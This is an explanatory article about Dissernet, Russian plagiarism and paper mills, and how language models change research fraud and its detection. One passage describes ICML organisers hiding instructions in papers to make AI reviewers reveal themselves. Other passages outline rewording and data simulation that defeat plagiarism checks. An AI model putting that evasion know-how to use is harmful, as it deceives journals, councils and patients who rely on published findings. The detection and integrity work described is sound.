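# Mikhail Gelfand on AI, paper mills and research integrity: the view from Dissernet

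## Gelfand, Dissernet and how it finds academic fraud

Mikhail Gelfand (born 1963) is a Russian bioinformatician who uses computation to study genomes. He co-founded Dissernet, a volunteer network that has exposed plagiarized dissertations since 2013. He holds a PhD in mathematics and a higher doctorate in biology. A 2017 conference page, BiATA's *Mikhail S. Gelfand*, listed him as a professor at Moscow State University and at Skoltech, a research university in Moscow, and as head for science at the Kharkevich Institute for Information Transmission Problems. He has since become Skoltech's vice president for biomedical research. He has been deputy editor of the science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, and in 2013 he sat on the Russian opposition's Coordination Council and on the public council of the Ministry of Education and Science. In 2018 he joined the Russian Academy of Sciences' new commission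 against falsified research.

Gelfand, the physicists Andrey Rostovtsev and Andrey Zayakin, and the journalist Sergey Parkhomenko started Dissernet in the spring of 2013. They modelled it on VroniPlag, a German wiki that grew out of the plagiarism scandal around the defence minister Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg. The founders had different motives, according to *«Диссернет»*, a book chapter by Teplitsa of Social Technologies. Zayakin wanted to punish members of parliament who had voted to stop Americans adopting Russian children, and reasoned that plagiarism in a thesis is far easier to prove than bad character. Rostovtsev was curious how common copying was, and expected a couple of dozen cases at most.

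Gelfand became involved through the case of Andrei Andriyanov, a chemist with a degree in history who was the new director of a Moscow State University boarding school for young mathematicians. Alumni of the school found copied text in his thesis and went to Gelfand. Together they traced it to a group at Moscow State Pedagogical University that produced fraudulent theses in large numbers. In the interview *Историки и «Диссернет»*, Rostovtsev (2026) recalled that Andriyanov defended himself by inviting journalists to his office and showing them history journals that appeared to contain his articles. Within about fifteen minutes of the photographs going online, readers who knew those journals noticed that the odd and even pages were swapped. Someone had printed a single copy of each journal for Andriyanov, and the articles had never been published. Rostovtsev thinks Andriyanov believed the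 journals were real, but according to Teplitsa's chapter, he falsified them himself. If Rostovtsev is right, customers could already buy a thesis and a publication record as one package. A ministry commission later examined the university, and eleven people lost their degrees.

### How a case runs

Dissernet draws mainly on the Russian State Library, which collects the country's dissertations. The network has downloaded the library's whole electronic collection, but if a thesis exists only on paper, somebody has to scan it at a university library. Occasionally there is no copy to scan. In 2019 Dissernet found that the Russian State Library lacked 1,052 theses defended at one St Petersburg university, although it held their abstracts. The texts arrived after Zayakin complained to the Higher Attestation Commission (VAK), the state body that oversees academic degrees, but it remains unclear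 when they were written.

The next step is text matching, which compares a document with earlier ones to find copied passages. Rostovtsev wrote the core program, which Dissernet calls the *Disserorubka*, roughly "thesis chopper". As he explained it to Teplitsa, the program reduces a text to a sequence of letters and takes stretches of 30 or 50 characters. A standard hash function turns each stretch into a number, and identical stretches always give the same number. The program does this for hundreds of thousands of dissertations and sorts the results, which puts equal numbers next to each other, so nobody has to compare every thesis with every other. One shared number means little, but a great many shared between two theses mean that one author copied the other, or that both copied a third.

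Thorough rewording defeats this method, since changing a word changes the number for every stretch that contains it. Rostovtsev answers that deep rewriting is laborious and that even a well-reworded thesis usually keeps some stretches unchanged. Dissernet has also worked with mathematical linguists on a program that found copying in journal articles despite synonyms and altered word order. It has mainly pursued crude, large-scale copying, which was plentiful, and some authors had changed only the title page. The volunteers also run texts through Antiplagiat, a commercial service open to anyone, but they keep their own tools closed. Rostovtsev worries that a plagiarist can put a draft through a public checker and then disguise whatever it flags.

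The program lists each thesis's page numbers in a table and marks the pages with copied text, using a different colour for each source. A volunteer then checks whether the passages are properly marked quotations and which of the two texts is older. A second person repeats the check before Dissernet publishes the case. The volunteers also check tables of results, because some authors copy a table and alter a few figures.

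None of this takes expertise in the subject of the thesis. Dissertation councils, the panels that hear a thesis defence and vote on the degree, sometimes ask Gelfand why a doctor of physics and mathematics has signed a complaint about a medical thesis. He usually replies that a secondary education is enough to put two texts side by side and see whether they coincide. Dmitry Livanov, the education minister at the time, held that only specialists could judge whether a borrowing was legitimate. Gelfand's argument is the stronger one when page after page is copied verbatim without attribution. But text matching needs an earlier text to match, so a worthless thesis that copies nobody passes. Dissernet found no plagiarism in the history doctorate of Vladimir Medinsky, then minister of culture, although historians attacked the work as unscholarly. The attempt to revoke that degree had to rest on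 scientific standards, and some of the scholars who criticized the dissertation later lost government posts, as Meduza reported in *Not your average academic integrity case* (2019).

After publication, Dissernet can apply to have the degree revoked. A dissertation council considers the application first, normally at the institution that awarded the degree, followed by VAK's expert councils. If the decision goes against the author, the ministry issues the order. Dissernet's opponents have often sat at both levels, since members of the networks that produced false theses also held seats on VAK's expert councils. Livanov's ministry gave the volunteers some leverage with a rule dissolving any council that twice cleared a plagiarist whom another council or VAK then stripped of the degree. Gelfand credits this rule with letting Dissernet break up many thesis factories. The ministry's order is not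 always final. In December 2026, Chernokon's *Отсидевший за взятки челябинский экс-чиновник засудил Минобрнауки из-за диссертации* reported that a former Chelyabinsk official had won back his degree by suing the ministry.

The time limit on applications to revoke a degree protects many plagiarists. Until 2014 an application had to be filed within three years of the defence; since then the limit has been ten years. In 2021 Dissernet therefore hurried to check every thesis from 2011 before the year ended. In August 2026 the ministry put out for public consultation a draft that would cut the limit to six years, on VAK's recommendation, according to the parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta in *Получить ученую степень станет сложнее* (2026). Under the draft, an application filed in December 2026 could reach back only to defences of December 2020, instead of December 2016. The newspaper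 argues that six years is enough to find violations and that evidence is hard to gather after a decade. The second point is weak for plagiarism, because the evidence is two dated texts in a library.

### The counts, and Dissernet today

By 2016 Dissernet had identified about 5,600 suspected plagiarists and published reports on roughly 1,300 of them. By 2022 Teplitsa put the total above 20,000 cases. Dissernet had fully documented 11,540 of these, and the rest showed signs of copying that nobody had yet fully examined. The volunteers had filed 1,606 applications. Councils or VAK had decided 1,247 of them in Dissernet's favour, and the ministry had stripped 832 people of their degrees. Dissernet therefore won more than three quarters of the cases it brought, but it brought cases against only a small share of the people it had documented, probably in large part because of the time limit. By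 2025 its site listed more than 40,000 people for all kinds of misconduct, including supervising or reviewing a plagiarized thesis. About 14,000 of them had plagiarized in their own dissertations. Some 1,700 had lost a degree.

Dissernet estimates that 3–5% of Russian dissertations contain blatant plagiarism. It found far higher rates among officials. Its figures for 2019 put the chance of finding a fake dissertation at 16% for the head of a Moscow school, 21% for a university rector and 41% for a member of the Duma, the lower house of parliament. These figures are rough because many people in those groups have no thesis, and there are few digitized earlier theses to compare with those from around 2000.

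The network still operates, but under worse conditions. Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator, has demanded that it take articles down, and Dissernet has had to ask lawyers how likely a complete block of its site is. In August 2022 the authorities detained Zayakin over a donation to Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, though Teplitsa did not think the prosecution was directly connected with Dissernet. Some participants wanted to stop work after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but most wanted to go on. Rostovtsev now lives in Montenegro and writes a series on international plagiarism for the outlet T-invariant with Dissernet's coordinator, Larisa Melikhova. One instalment, *The Second Iran-Iraq War* (2025), traces a trade in publications to a lecturer at Sechenov University in Moscow.

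### From theses to journals

The rules for degrees led Dissernet from theses to journals. Before the defence, a candidate has to publish articles in journals on VAK's list, and the people behind the thesis factories often sat on editorial boards as well. In 2016 Dissernet began a second project, which Rostovtsev, Kassian and colleagues describe in *The Journal Project of the Russian Dissernet* as a systematic search for misconduct in publications, from plagiarism and duplicate papers to stolen authorship and fake peer review.

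When the software finds two nearly identical articles, their author lists help to classify the case. If the articles have no author in common, the later one is plagiarism. If the authors are the same, they have published one paper twice. If the lists overlap only in part, somebody was probably added or removed regardless of who did the work, which Rostovtsev (2017) called fictitious authorship in the slides *Журнальный проект Диссернет*. Rostovtsev applied this test to 1,000 articles that had taken more than 80% of their text from elsewhere, all from VAK-listed journals. Plagiarism made up 38% of the cases, duplicate publication 37% and fictitious authorship 25%.

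Paper mills are businesses that sell places on a paper's author list, or whole papers. Moody's *Academic Journals In Russia Retract Over 800 Papers Because Of Plagiarism* described a Russian site that matched authors selling places with buyers, at around $500 to $3,000 a place. Some articles had as many as five places for sale, and buyers learned the name of the journal only after paying.

Dissernet could publish such findings but had no standing to make a journal act on them, while the Academy's commission had more standing. Teplitsa places the commission under VAK, but *«Хищнические» или «мусорные» журналы* (Koroleva, 2021), a presentation from one of the Academy's own institutes, identifies it as an advisory body to the Academy's presidium that makes wide use of Dissernet's results. The commission split off from an older one on pseudoscience in 2018, and Gelfand, Rostovtsev and Zayakin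 joined it. Inside Higher Ed reported that its members used software to search hundreds of Russian-language journals for overlapping text, then checked the suspicious papers by hand.

In 2019 the commission asked 541 journals to retract 2,528 papers. By January 2020 the journals had retracted at least 869, about a third, according to The Moscow Times in *Russian Journals Retract Almost 900 Papers After Falsification Probe* (2020). By the commission's count, that was almost a hundred times the number that Russian journals had retracted in all previous years together. Times Higher Education, in *Retractions mark 'significant moment' for Russian science*, put retractions worldwide in 2019 at almost 1,500. Of the 390 journals that replied, 263 agreed to retract everything on their list. Others retracted some papers or gave good reasons for keeping them, and eight refused to consider the request.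 The commission asked for five of those eight to be removed from the Russian citation index, Pesquisa FAPESP reported. Removal is a real penalty where careers depend on indexed papers.

The commission turned next to journals abroad. A predatory journal takes fees and publishes with little or no real peer review, and a resolution of the Academy's presidium, RAS (2020), held that the worst damage comes from those that get into the international databases Scopus and Web of Science. Some Russian authors filled these journals by running existing Russian papers through machine translation and submitting the English versions as new. Ordinary text matching misses such copies because the translation shares no run of letters with the original. Rostovtsev led the search for them. According to UkrINTEI's summary of the commission's 2020 report, *Плагіат за перекладом та недоброчесні автори у Scopus і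 WoS*, 94 foreign journals had published 174 translated copies and another 85 papers listing co-authors with no evident contribution. More than 1,100 authors had taken part in the translated plagiarism. Nine of the journals also accepted papers that were deliberately pseudoscientific. By the end of 2020 Scopus and Web of Science had dropped many of the journals on the commission's list, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Unethical Practices in Research and Publishing* (2021). The copying continued, and language models have since made the translation better and cheaper.

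### Gelfand on causes and harm

Speaking to Teplitsa around 2022, Gelfand attributed thesis fraud more to institutions than to dishonest individuals. Certain dissertation councils existed to produce false degrees. A professor helped a first generation of students through their defences, and those students gained degrees and council seats and helped the next. Dissernet's volunteers call these family trees "bushes" and trace them back to the root by checking who copied from whom. One professor at a Moscow university had helped 58 people who plagiarized their theses. Gelfand saw destroying these degree factories as Dissernet's practical aim, and thought exposing a single minister or governor did comparatively little to achieve it.

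Gelfand is ambivalent about the famous cases. They brought Dissernet its volunteers and public attention, but they also gave it a reputation as a political project and ended its contact with the ministry. He said it would have been wiser to keep quiet for a couple of years, strip a couple of hundred professors of their degrees and only then take on members of parliament. But then nobody would have heard of Dissernet or come to help.

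The factories served people who wanted a degree for show. Gelfand joked that a candidate's diploma (the first Russian research degree, roughly a PhD) used to make a birthday present, along with a ten-litre bottle of whisky and some caviar. Rostovtsev has put more weight on money. In a 2019 lecture he traced the copying to the degree's value as a symbol, but in his 2026 interview he reasoned as a physicist that if people pay for theses and nobody checks them, nobody will bother to write one. Gelfand thinks exposure changed attitudes, because a reputation depends largely on what a person has *not* done, and copying a thesis came to seem shameful. He says the number of theses defended each year in Russia had halved by 2015, though it is hard to establish how much of that was due to Dissernet.

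Gelfand's own interest is medicine, which he handles for Dissernet. According to Skoltech, he also discussed the network's importance for the medical community in an interview with PCR.NEWS. He told Teplitsa that when an economist passes off tractor output in one region as chemical output in another, no one is worse off, because no one needed either figure. In medicine, an author may change the name of the disease or drug but keep the patients' results, which puts a false finding about a real drug into the literature. Gelfand pointed out that he might one day be given that drug. At VAK hearings, doctors have looked him in the eye and lied, and he asked who would want such a person as a surgeon. Other doctors wept at the hearings. He described a woman who had come from Omsk to defend her thesis in Moscow and had practised for ten years before strangers came to take her degree away. He felt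 sorry for her and called the work psychologically hard.

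## Gelfand on generative AI and the production of fake research

Gelfand does not appear to have spoken publicly about using language models (AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produce text on request) to commit or detect research fraud. He gives many interviews, so a passing remark may exist, but the recent ones were about other things. In September 2026 he told Gazeta.Ru that nobody can predict one person's success from a genome, according to Monavista's *Биоинформатик Гельфанд рассказал, существуют ли «гены успеха»* (2026). The same month he explained to the state broadcaster RT how researchers tell ancient DNA from modern contamination. His long interview with PCR.NEWS covered topics from splicing and RNA editing in octopuses to Dissernet and the prospects for science in Russia, according to Skoltech. The newspaper he helped to edit, *Troitsky Variant* (2023), published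 an article about ChatGPT and how AI makes a fool of itself, but Valentin Bazhanov wrote it.

His older statements are still relevant, though what follows is inferred from them. His point that a secondary education is enough to judge a plagiarism case depends on having two texts to compare. If a language model wrote the thesis, there is only one, and judging it takes specialist knowledge that Dissernet has mostly been able to do without. However, his account of causes suggests that language models would matter less, because a council that exists to produce false degrees never needed its candidates to write convincing text.

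### What a faker used to have to do

Before language models, faking a thesis or article took several steps, some much harder than others. The faker first had to find a source close enough to the intended subject, preferably one that few people had read. Copying it took minutes. The faker then had to replace the old region, company or drug with a new one consistently throughout the text and tables, and careless authors left traces at this stage.

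The translated copies that the Academy's commission found in foreign journals date from before ChatGPT, when ordinary machine translation was already good enough to get them published. T-invariant has described how this kind of plagiarism grew into a commercial scheme that served both Russian and Ukrainian scholars. Language models did not make such plagiarism possible, but they improve the English and can adjust the style to a particular journal.

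Language models greatly reduce the work of disguising copied text. Rostovtsev defended text matching on the grounds that deep rewriting is laborious, but a model can reword a chapter in minutes, and reword it again if a plagiarism checker still flags something. There is still a source, and a person whose work was taken, but the two documents may no longer share enough unbroken stretches of text for a program to connect them.

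A reader who knows the original paper can sometimes still recognize a reworded copy. T-invariant reported that the American scientist Sam Payne received a manuscript to review and found that it was his own article from three years earlier, with five employees of Sechenov University listed as authors. The manuscript was traced to International Publisher, a Moscow company that produces fake articles and places them in major foreign journals for money. Rewording alone would probably not have fooled Payne, because the study was his. But journals rarely pick the original author as a reviewer, and a paper mill with a language model can change the study as well as the wording.

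Inventing data has also become easier. A plausible table of patients needs values that vary by realistic amounts and agree with the averages in the text. People without statistical training used to find this hard, so they usually copied a real table and changed a few figures. Today's models can write and run a short program that generates several hundred imaginary patients with whatever average and spread the user asks for. They can also draft replies to a reviewer who doubts the results. For the false medical findings that worry Gelfand most, the ability to invent data matters more than fluent prose, because a doctor may act on the numbers.

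### Why new text leaves nothing to match

The most radical change is that a faker no longer needs a source. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from a range of likely continuations, usually with some randomness. Dissernet's program compares stretches of up to 50 letters, or roughly eight words of Russian. If, for illustration, the model had three equally likely choices at every word, it could write eight words in 3⁸ = 6,561 ways and forty words in about 10¹⁹ ways. Real text is more predictable, but the same request will still seldom produce the same page twice, and it is even less likely to produce a page that is already in the Russian State Library.

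Some passages will still match, because academic Russian is full of stock phrases and models occasionally reproduce parts of their training data. These scattered matches are not enough evidence for a case.

Plagiarism can become easier to detect over time as libraries digitize older work. Someone who copied from a source available only on paper in 2005 could be caught once a library scanned it. Scanning more old theses doesn't help detect AI-generated text that has no source. Ekaterina Tikhomirova, a professor at the Moscow nuclear university MEPhI, told RT in October 2026 that plagiarism checkers and AI-text detectors both lag well behind the models.

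### A thesis in 23 hours

The best-known Russian example came within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In early 2023 Alexander Zhadan, a student at the Russian State University for the Humanities in Moscow, described on Twitter how he had produced his graduation thesis with the chatbot in 23 hours. The thesis scored 82% original in the plagiarism check and passed. The university let the pass stand after Zhadan's disclosure.

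An originality score, such as the 82% here, is poorly suited to this situation because it measures how much of the text has no match elsewhere that the checker can find, not who wrote it. Honest students often score lower because they quote laws, textbooks and earlier studies, so a student who writes nothing can score higher than one who reads widely.

The case is weaker evidence about research fraud than its fame suggests, because Zhadan defended a bachelor's thesis, which goes before an examination board and not a dissertation council. No checker or examiner caught the deception, so the case doesn't show how many others did the same and kept quiet. It did show that an early version of ChatGPT, far weaker than today's models, was good enough for a pass. That spring, in an editorial in the journal *Higher Education in Russia* titled *ChatGPT в высшем образовании и науке*, Ivakhnenko and Nikolsky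 (2023) asked whether the chatbot was a threat or a valuable resource.

Many students have since started using these tools. Checks found signs of AI in one of every three Russian student papers examined in the second quarter of 2026, according to CNews's *В каждой третьей студенческой работе в России найдены следы ИИ* (2026). That figure depends on the accuracy of the detection software, and it includes both students who had a chatbot tidy two paragraphs and students who had it write everything.

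### Evidence of scale

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) contains the largest recent count of organized fraud. The researchers gathered lists of more than 32,700 papers that investigators had linked to paper mills. The number of suspected paper-mill papers was doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole took about 15 years to double. These rates are equivalent to annual growth of roughly 59% and 5%.

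These are suspected cases, and the lists include only those that somebody noticed, so part of the growth may reflect more people looking. Much of it also predates ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The study is therefore little help in judging what language models have done. It describes an industry that already existed when they arrived and that depended on people inside the journals. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues found a small group of editors who had handled 1.3% of its papers but about 30% of those it later retracted. This fits Gelfand's picture of the thesis factories, where the fraud also involved the people whose job was to stop it.

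One trace that does come from language models is the names they invent. When asked to make up a scientist, models tend to return the same names again and again. Life.ru's *1655 статей от имени ИИ* (2026) reported that researchers from Samsung and the University of Warsaw searched academic databases for such names and found them credited with studies that do not exist. The figure in the headline is 1,655 papers.

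That is a small number compared with the millions of papers that journals publish each year, and these papers are an unusual kind of fake. Paper mills make money by putting real customers' names on papers, so a search for invented people would not find their usual products. The finding is better evidence of how little it now takes to produce a fake record than of how many fake papers exist. Somebody evidently thought it worth producing papers that no living person could put on a CV, perhaps to fill a journal or to cite other papers, though the names alone do not show why.

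On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where mainly physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September and a record at the time. Either very prolific submitters had not been the main source of the growth, or their co-authors had started taking turns submitting papers.

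arXiv's figures matter here because checking manuscripts takes human time, although none of them measures fraud. A moderator or reviewer with twice as many manuscripts has half as long for each, which helps people who submit fake papers. A cap on each submitter works only if submitters are real and distinct people, and the invented authors suggest that this will become harder to assume.

### Fraud, language help and thin papers

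A text can show signs of AI without being fake. Fraud involves a false claim about who did the work or whether anyone did it. A chemist who runs a real experiment and has a language model correct the English makes no such claim. Researchers in Russia commonly need this help because careers there have depended on publishing in international journals. Twenty-four members of the Russian Academy of Sciences have published an article on how to use AI in preparing papers, which Kommersant's *Компас в руках исследователя* (2026) calls the first such rules in Russian science. One of them, Skoltech's rector Yulia Gorbunova, compared the tools to a vacuum cleaner, which nobody refuses to use at home. Gelfand works at Skoltech but does not necessarily share her opinion.

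The thin papers that trouble arXiv's moderators are a separate problem from fake research. An author who splits one modest result into four papers, each now quick to write, wastes readers' time but does not deceive them about the result, so a rule against fraud does not cover the practice.

Carelessness is harder to classify. Specialists at Herzen University in St Petersburg have been tracing unreliable information that reached reputable journals and conference proceedings, and in March 2026 they presented a service against what they call "new plagiarism". They attribute such cases to researchers' incompetent use of generative AI, according to www1.ru's *A "Black List" of Scientific Fakes May Appear in Russia* (2026). An author who trusts a chatbot's false statement has not set out to cheat, but the next person who cites it still repeats a false statement. An outsider can rarely tell whether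 the author lied or just did not check.

### Fraud that did not need AI

Russian research fraud was already widespread without language models, which is a reason to doubt that they will transform it. Dissernet documented thousands of plagiarized theses from years when the main tools were a scanner and a word processor. As Rostovtsev reasons, copying a whole thesis takes the least effort where nobody checks, and a chatbot would only add work.

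Text was also a small part of what customers paid for. Buyers on the Russian authorship market wanted their names on papers in indexed journals, and doctoral candidates wanted the council's vote, neither of which a language model can supply. If the trade is limited by how hard it is to place papers and find people willing to collude, cheaper text will mostly lead to generated papers replacing copied ones, with little change in the total number. The business was still operating in July 2025, when *Troitsky Variant* (2025) published Artyom Elyshkin's investigation of what it called yet another factory of pseudoscientific articles.

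This reply is convincing for the corrupt councils, but less so for people whom the fear of exposure kept honest. If Gelfand is even partly right that exposure changed attitudes, the risk of being caught was deterring some fraud, and generated text lowers that risk sharply. An official who is afraid to sign a copied thesis today might well sign a generated one, because it would not match any earlier text.

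If Dissernet's program finds fewer copied theses among those defended in the late 2020s, that could mean that Russian candidates have become more honest, or only that they have switched from copying text to generating it with AI.

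## Whether AI makes fraud easier to detect

Investigators need a way to tell a generated thesis from an honest one without finding an earlier text, and AI may provide one. A language model can look up every reference in a thesis, recalculate the tables and follow the argument, in almost any field and for very little money. Investigators also benefit from later improvements in AI, because a thesis defended in 2026 will still be in the library in 2030, when anyone can check it with a better model, while its author could test it only against the tools of 2026. How useful these checks are depends on the kind of evidence the AI produces.

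### Traces of a chatbot

The crudest evidence is chatbot text that the author forgot to delete. ChatGPT used to have a button labelled "Regenerate response", and some authors copied the label into their papers along with the answer. Retraction Watch reported in 2023 that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, had posted more than 30 such papers on PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on published work. Cabanac had also found the words "As an AI language model, I" in nine papers. Anyone can search for these phrases and check the results without AI. But the method catches only careless people, and the phrases show only that someone used a chatbot on the text, perhaps just to correct the English.

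Invented references are more useful. Without looking up sources, a language model can produce a plausible title, authors and journal for a paper that does not exist. GPTZero, which sells an AI-text detector, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and listed 100 confirmed invented references in 51 of them, about 1%. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. The company profits from such findings, but readers can check them by looking for the cited papers.

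*Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post by the blogger Jessica, described a debate among computer scientists over whether conferences should retract papers with invented references or let the authors correct them. An invented reference shows that the author cited something unread, but the experiment may still be real. A thesis with dozens of invented references is harder to excuse. Models that search the web before they cite will probably make this trace of AI use rarer.

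Organisers can also plant a trace that reveals AI use. The machine-learning conference ICML requires authors to review other submissions and banned them from using AI to do it. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out, telling any AI to include certain phrases in its review. They caught about 2% of authors and rejected their papers. The phrases are strong evidence because an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use them by chance. However, the method works only when investigators control the document given to the AI, and they don't control what doctoral candidates type into a chatbot.

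### How AI-text detectors work

Most AI-text detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into categories. Developers collect texts by people and by language models, ideally on the same subjects. The program gives each text a score, and training adjusts its internal numbers until generated texts tend to score high and human ones low. The developers then choose the score above which the program flags a text. Lowering this threshold catches more generated texts but also wrongly flags more human ones.

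The Russian company Antiplagiat had an early detector of this kind. In *Artificially generated text fragments search in academic documents* (2023), Gritsai, Grabovoy and colleagues, all at the company, reported an F1 score of 0.968 for Russian and 0.825 for English. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged texts that really are generated, with recall (R), the share of generated texts that the detector flags. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), so a perfect detector scores 1, and a poor result on either measure lowers the score. F1 does not show what share of honest authors the detector flags, which is the figure an accused person would care about.

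These scores also apply only to the kinds of text in the test. CoAT, a study of artificial texts in Russian, found that detectors fail on unfamiliar models and subjects. Alexander Shirnin, who helped build two detectors for scientific papers, made a similar point in HSE University's *AI vs AI*. In one competition the organisers changed the topics between training and testing, and he compared the detectors to a student who has learned to solve only one type of problem.

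Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested how well detectors work on language models newer than those they were trained on. They had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in the American journal *PNAS* before ChatGPT existed. They then trained detectors and set each one's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version they were judging typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Those trained only on the same company's earlier versions usually caught more than 85%, but they caught just 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Those two versions also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary, so the detectors had probably learned largely to recognise each model's characteristic words.

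Keeping up with every release did not fully solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors together and caught nearly everything, but they also wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram, a commercial detector that some conferences and journals use, flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

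Other results from 2026 range from excellent to very poor. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human and 200 generated texts, and neither made a mistake. This doesn't rule out a 1% rate of false accusations, because a detector with that rate would still clear all 200 human texts about 13% of the time. *SnapJudge* (2026) used mathematical papers and two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of the models' passages as AI or mixed. The study's own text detector caught 27% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs at first, and 65% after the researchers added some passages from the two models to its training data. Retraining can therefore help a detector catch a new model's text, but only after somebody has collected samples, and authors can use the model in the meantime.

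General-purpose models may be better detectors than the specialized programs. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon identified whether a person or an AI had written the prose with 94–95% accuracy, and almost never mislabelled human writing as AI. They identified whether the ideas came from a person or an AI with 89–90% accuracy. In 2024, GPT-4o got both answers right for only 27% of a sample of documents, compared with 91% for the best current models. The judgement about ideas matters more for detecting fraud, since help with language alone is not fraud, but it is also less reliable.

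### A match and a probability

Suppose a university receives 1,000 theses, 100 of them written by language models. A detector catches 90% of the generated theses and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 generated theses and 45 human-written ones, so a third of its flags are wrong, and it misses the other ten generated theses. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how common cheating is. If only ten of the 1,000 theses are generated, the same detector flags nine of them and about 50 human-written ones, so roughly 85% of its flags are wrong.

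A false positive rate of 5% is pessimistic for the best current tools. At 1%, the detector in the first case would flag nine honest authors as well as the 90 guilty ones. At the rate Pangram achieved on *PNAS* abstracts, it would probably flag no honest authors. But those abstracts were short, polished and in English, and results may differ for a Russian thesis on regional economics. Dissernet also works on a much larger scale than one university. Among 100,000 honest theses, a 1% false positive rate would produce 1,000 false accusations.

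Detectors have a deeper problem than their error rate, because their scores give a reader nothing to compare. When Dissernet accuses someone of copying, a reader can put the thesis beside its source and see that the pages match, which by Gelfand's standard takes only a secondary education. The accused may have an explanation but cannot dispute the match. An honest author can answer a detector's score only by producing drafts or raw data, or by showing a command of the subject, while a dishonest one can simply deny it. The company that makes the detector may also update it next month and get a different score for the same text.

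A detector score alone is therefore a poor basis for naming someone in public, and probably a worse one for revoking a degree. Dissernet's applications have succeeded because they set out copied passages that a council could verify. If an application relied on a detector, the council, and perhaps later a court, would have to trust a program it could not inspect. Even if everyone accepted that a model had written the sentences, the applicants would still have to show that this broke a rule or that the research was false.

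Some institutions act on detector results anyway. Nakajima and Mizuno note that in 2026 one NeurIPS track ran every submission through Pangram and rejected 178 of them, 18.4% of the total, without review. A conference can tolerate mistakes that a body revoking degrees cannot, because a rejected author can submit elsewhere. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled human-written essays as AI. But GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts. "Mixed" verdicts need particular care because scientists who use AI only for language help could easily receive one.

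Antiplagiat puts the chance of a false positive at no more than 1%, but its memo to institutions on generated texts says there can be no proof that a text was generated, because nobody can be 100% certain that a person did not write it. Its system marks a document as suspicious and shows which pages caused the flag. An expert should then read those pages for broken logic, repeated ideas, mangled terms and false references, and can remove the flag with a comment. The company also warns that generated text can score extremely high for originality, as Zhadan's thesis did, and says that judging work by such percentages is out of date.

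The department, dissertation council or journal then decides under its own rules. Antiplagiat advises institutions to add a clause on AI if they have none. It also says that even one of the listed defects is enough to send a text back for revision, whoever wrote it. This is sensible, since a false reference is a fault in any thesis and an expert can demonstrate it. But it works only if the expert wants to find faults. A council that exists to produce false degrees would review the flags on its own theses and could remove them all.

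Detectors may be more useful for finding such councils than for judging individuals. If a detector flagged 40% of one council's recent theses and 3% of those at similar councils, random errors would not explain the gap, although differences in subject or in how much language help they allow might. Investigators could measure the false positive rate by running the detector on the same council's theses from before ChatGPT. They would still need other evidence against each author.

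### Checking the content

AI helps investigators most clearly with translated plagiarism. A program can translate a whole collection into one language and then look for matches. It can also convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then search for passages with similar numbers, even if the language or wording differs. These methods find many of the reworded and translated copies that Rostovtsev's exact matching misses. The AI only flags a pair of texts, and a person who reads both languages can confirm the match, so the final evidence is still the match itself. The same is true when an image or a table of results appears in two papers under different captions.

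Checking a paper is harder when there is no source to compare it with, but AI has improved quickly here too. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published machine-learning papers, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text. A second pass of the model removed doubtful objections. The researchers then examined 316 objections and confirmed 263, or 83%. When they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, the checker found 60% of them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested error detection on AI-generated papers about public policy. When each paper contained a single error, the share detected rose from around 30% to 99% in eighteen months.

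Mistakes are so common, however, that finding one is weak evidence of fraud. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*) ran an AI workflow on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles and found discrepancies with the published results in 3,460, more than three quarters. Most of those economists are presumably honest. Cheng (2026, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*) reported on an audit of ICML papers and stressed that a failure to reproduce a result is far from proof of fraud, because files go missing and software goes out of date. One audited paper advertised a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. The difference could be a lie or a mix-up between two versions.

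Content checks may also work better on old fakes than on new ones. When someone alters a table by hand, the averages often become inconsistent with the other figures. Someone who simulates the data gets consistent figures and can run the same checker before submitting. Catching that person may require the original patient records, which no program can recover from the text.

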